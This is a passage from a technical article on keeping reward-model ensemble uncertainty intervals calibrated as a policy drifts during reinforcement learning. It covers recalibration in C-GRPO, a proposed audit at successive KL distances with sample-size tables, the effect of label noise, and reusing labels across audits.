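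Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) recalibrate in this way during reinforcement learning in *C-GRPO*. The current policy periodically generates new answers to 200 calibration problems, and conformal thresholds computed from those answers determine how many answers to draw for each training problem. This cut the number of training answers by 49% to 70% without reducing accuracy. The researchers recommend using separate halves of the calibration set to choose the permitted miss rate and to compute the thresholds. Recalibration takes little effort here because a program can check the answers, whereas for open-ended conversation people would have to judge new responses each time. Pan and colleagues instead calibrate their reward intervals once, before reinforcement learning begins.

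Fresh calibration applies only to the policy that wrote the responses. If the developer puts the new α into an uncertainty penalty and resumes training, the policy changes again. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same circular problem in control engineering, where a controller's safety margin depends on a model's errors and those errors depend on how the controller behaves. Its method recalibrates on data from each new controller and allows in advance for a limited increase in error at the next update. Doing this for a language model would require a limit on how much the reward model's errors can grow in one update, and nobody knows how to calculate that limit.

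### An audit at successive KL distances

A practical compromise is to measure α at several points during training. The following design combines the methods above and does not come from a published experiment.

1. Before training, fix the ensemble, the confidence level p, the method of measuring quality and a list of KL distances, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 nats.
2. When the policy reaches one of these distances, save a copy. Draw new prompts, and sample one response to each from the saved policy and a reference response from the starting policy.
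3. Measure the quality gap between the two responses, subtract it from the ensemble's predicted gap, and divide the result by the spread of the gap.
4. Compute α from the absolute values of these residuals, and record their average with the signs kept.
5. Compare both numbers with those for the starting policy.

A rising α shows that the intervals have become too narrow. A rising average shows that the scores have become too high.

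The sample size depends on the purpose. The table assumes independent labels and intervals with a stated coverage of 90%, except in the third row, which assumes normal residuals and p = 0.683. The sample sizes in the first two rows give an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Purpose | Labels at each distance | Labels at all six |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a fall in coverage from 90% to 80% | 69 | 414 |
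| Detect a fall in coverage from 90% to 85% | 252 | 1,512 |
| Estimate α with a standard error of 5% | 370 | 2,220 |
| Keep the miss rate below 15%, with 95% confidence at each distance | 600 | 3,600 |
| The same, with 95% confidence at all six together | 958 | 5,748 |

Reweighting labels from the starting policy to match 370 fresh labels from the optimised policy would take at least 20,000 labels at a KL divergence of 4 nats and 1.1 million at 8 nats. The audit needs more fresh labels than the table shows if the same annotators judge many responses. Its annotators should not be the ones whose comparisons trained the ensemble.

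Each label here is a measured quality gap, and noise in that measurement inflates α. Suppose the ensemble's true error has a standard deviation of 0.6 and the developer estimates each gap from ten judges, with a standard error of 0.69. The apparent error then has a standard deviation of 0.91, which makes α about 50% too large. The developer can correct the typical size of the errors by subtracting the known noise variance, but cannot recover each residual this way. The audit is easier on tasks where a program or an expert can measure quality directly, although the result may not hold for open-ended conversation.

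Checking only the average takes less work, because one judgement per comparison is enough. Suppose the ensemble predicts that 80% of judges will prefer the new policy's responses to the starting policy's, but judges prefer them in only 60% of 200 comparisons. The standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so the scores clearly overstate the improvement. This check takes about 17 hours at five minutes per comparison, but it does not show how wide the intervals should be.

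Labels from one audit can also help with the next, because the shift that matters is now between two neighbouring policies. Labels on the winners of best-of-n keep 75% of their value for best-of-2n, whatever n is, as long as the same ensemble ranks the responses. A developer who doubles n at each step would need only a modest number of new labels each time.

If the developer uses the audit to decide which saved policy to release, the chosen policy needs another batch of labels that played no part in the choice. The earlier labels can then go into the training data, so that the next ensemble learns from responses that the current one overrated. The next ensemble will need its own calibration, because its errors and the policy trained against it will be different.
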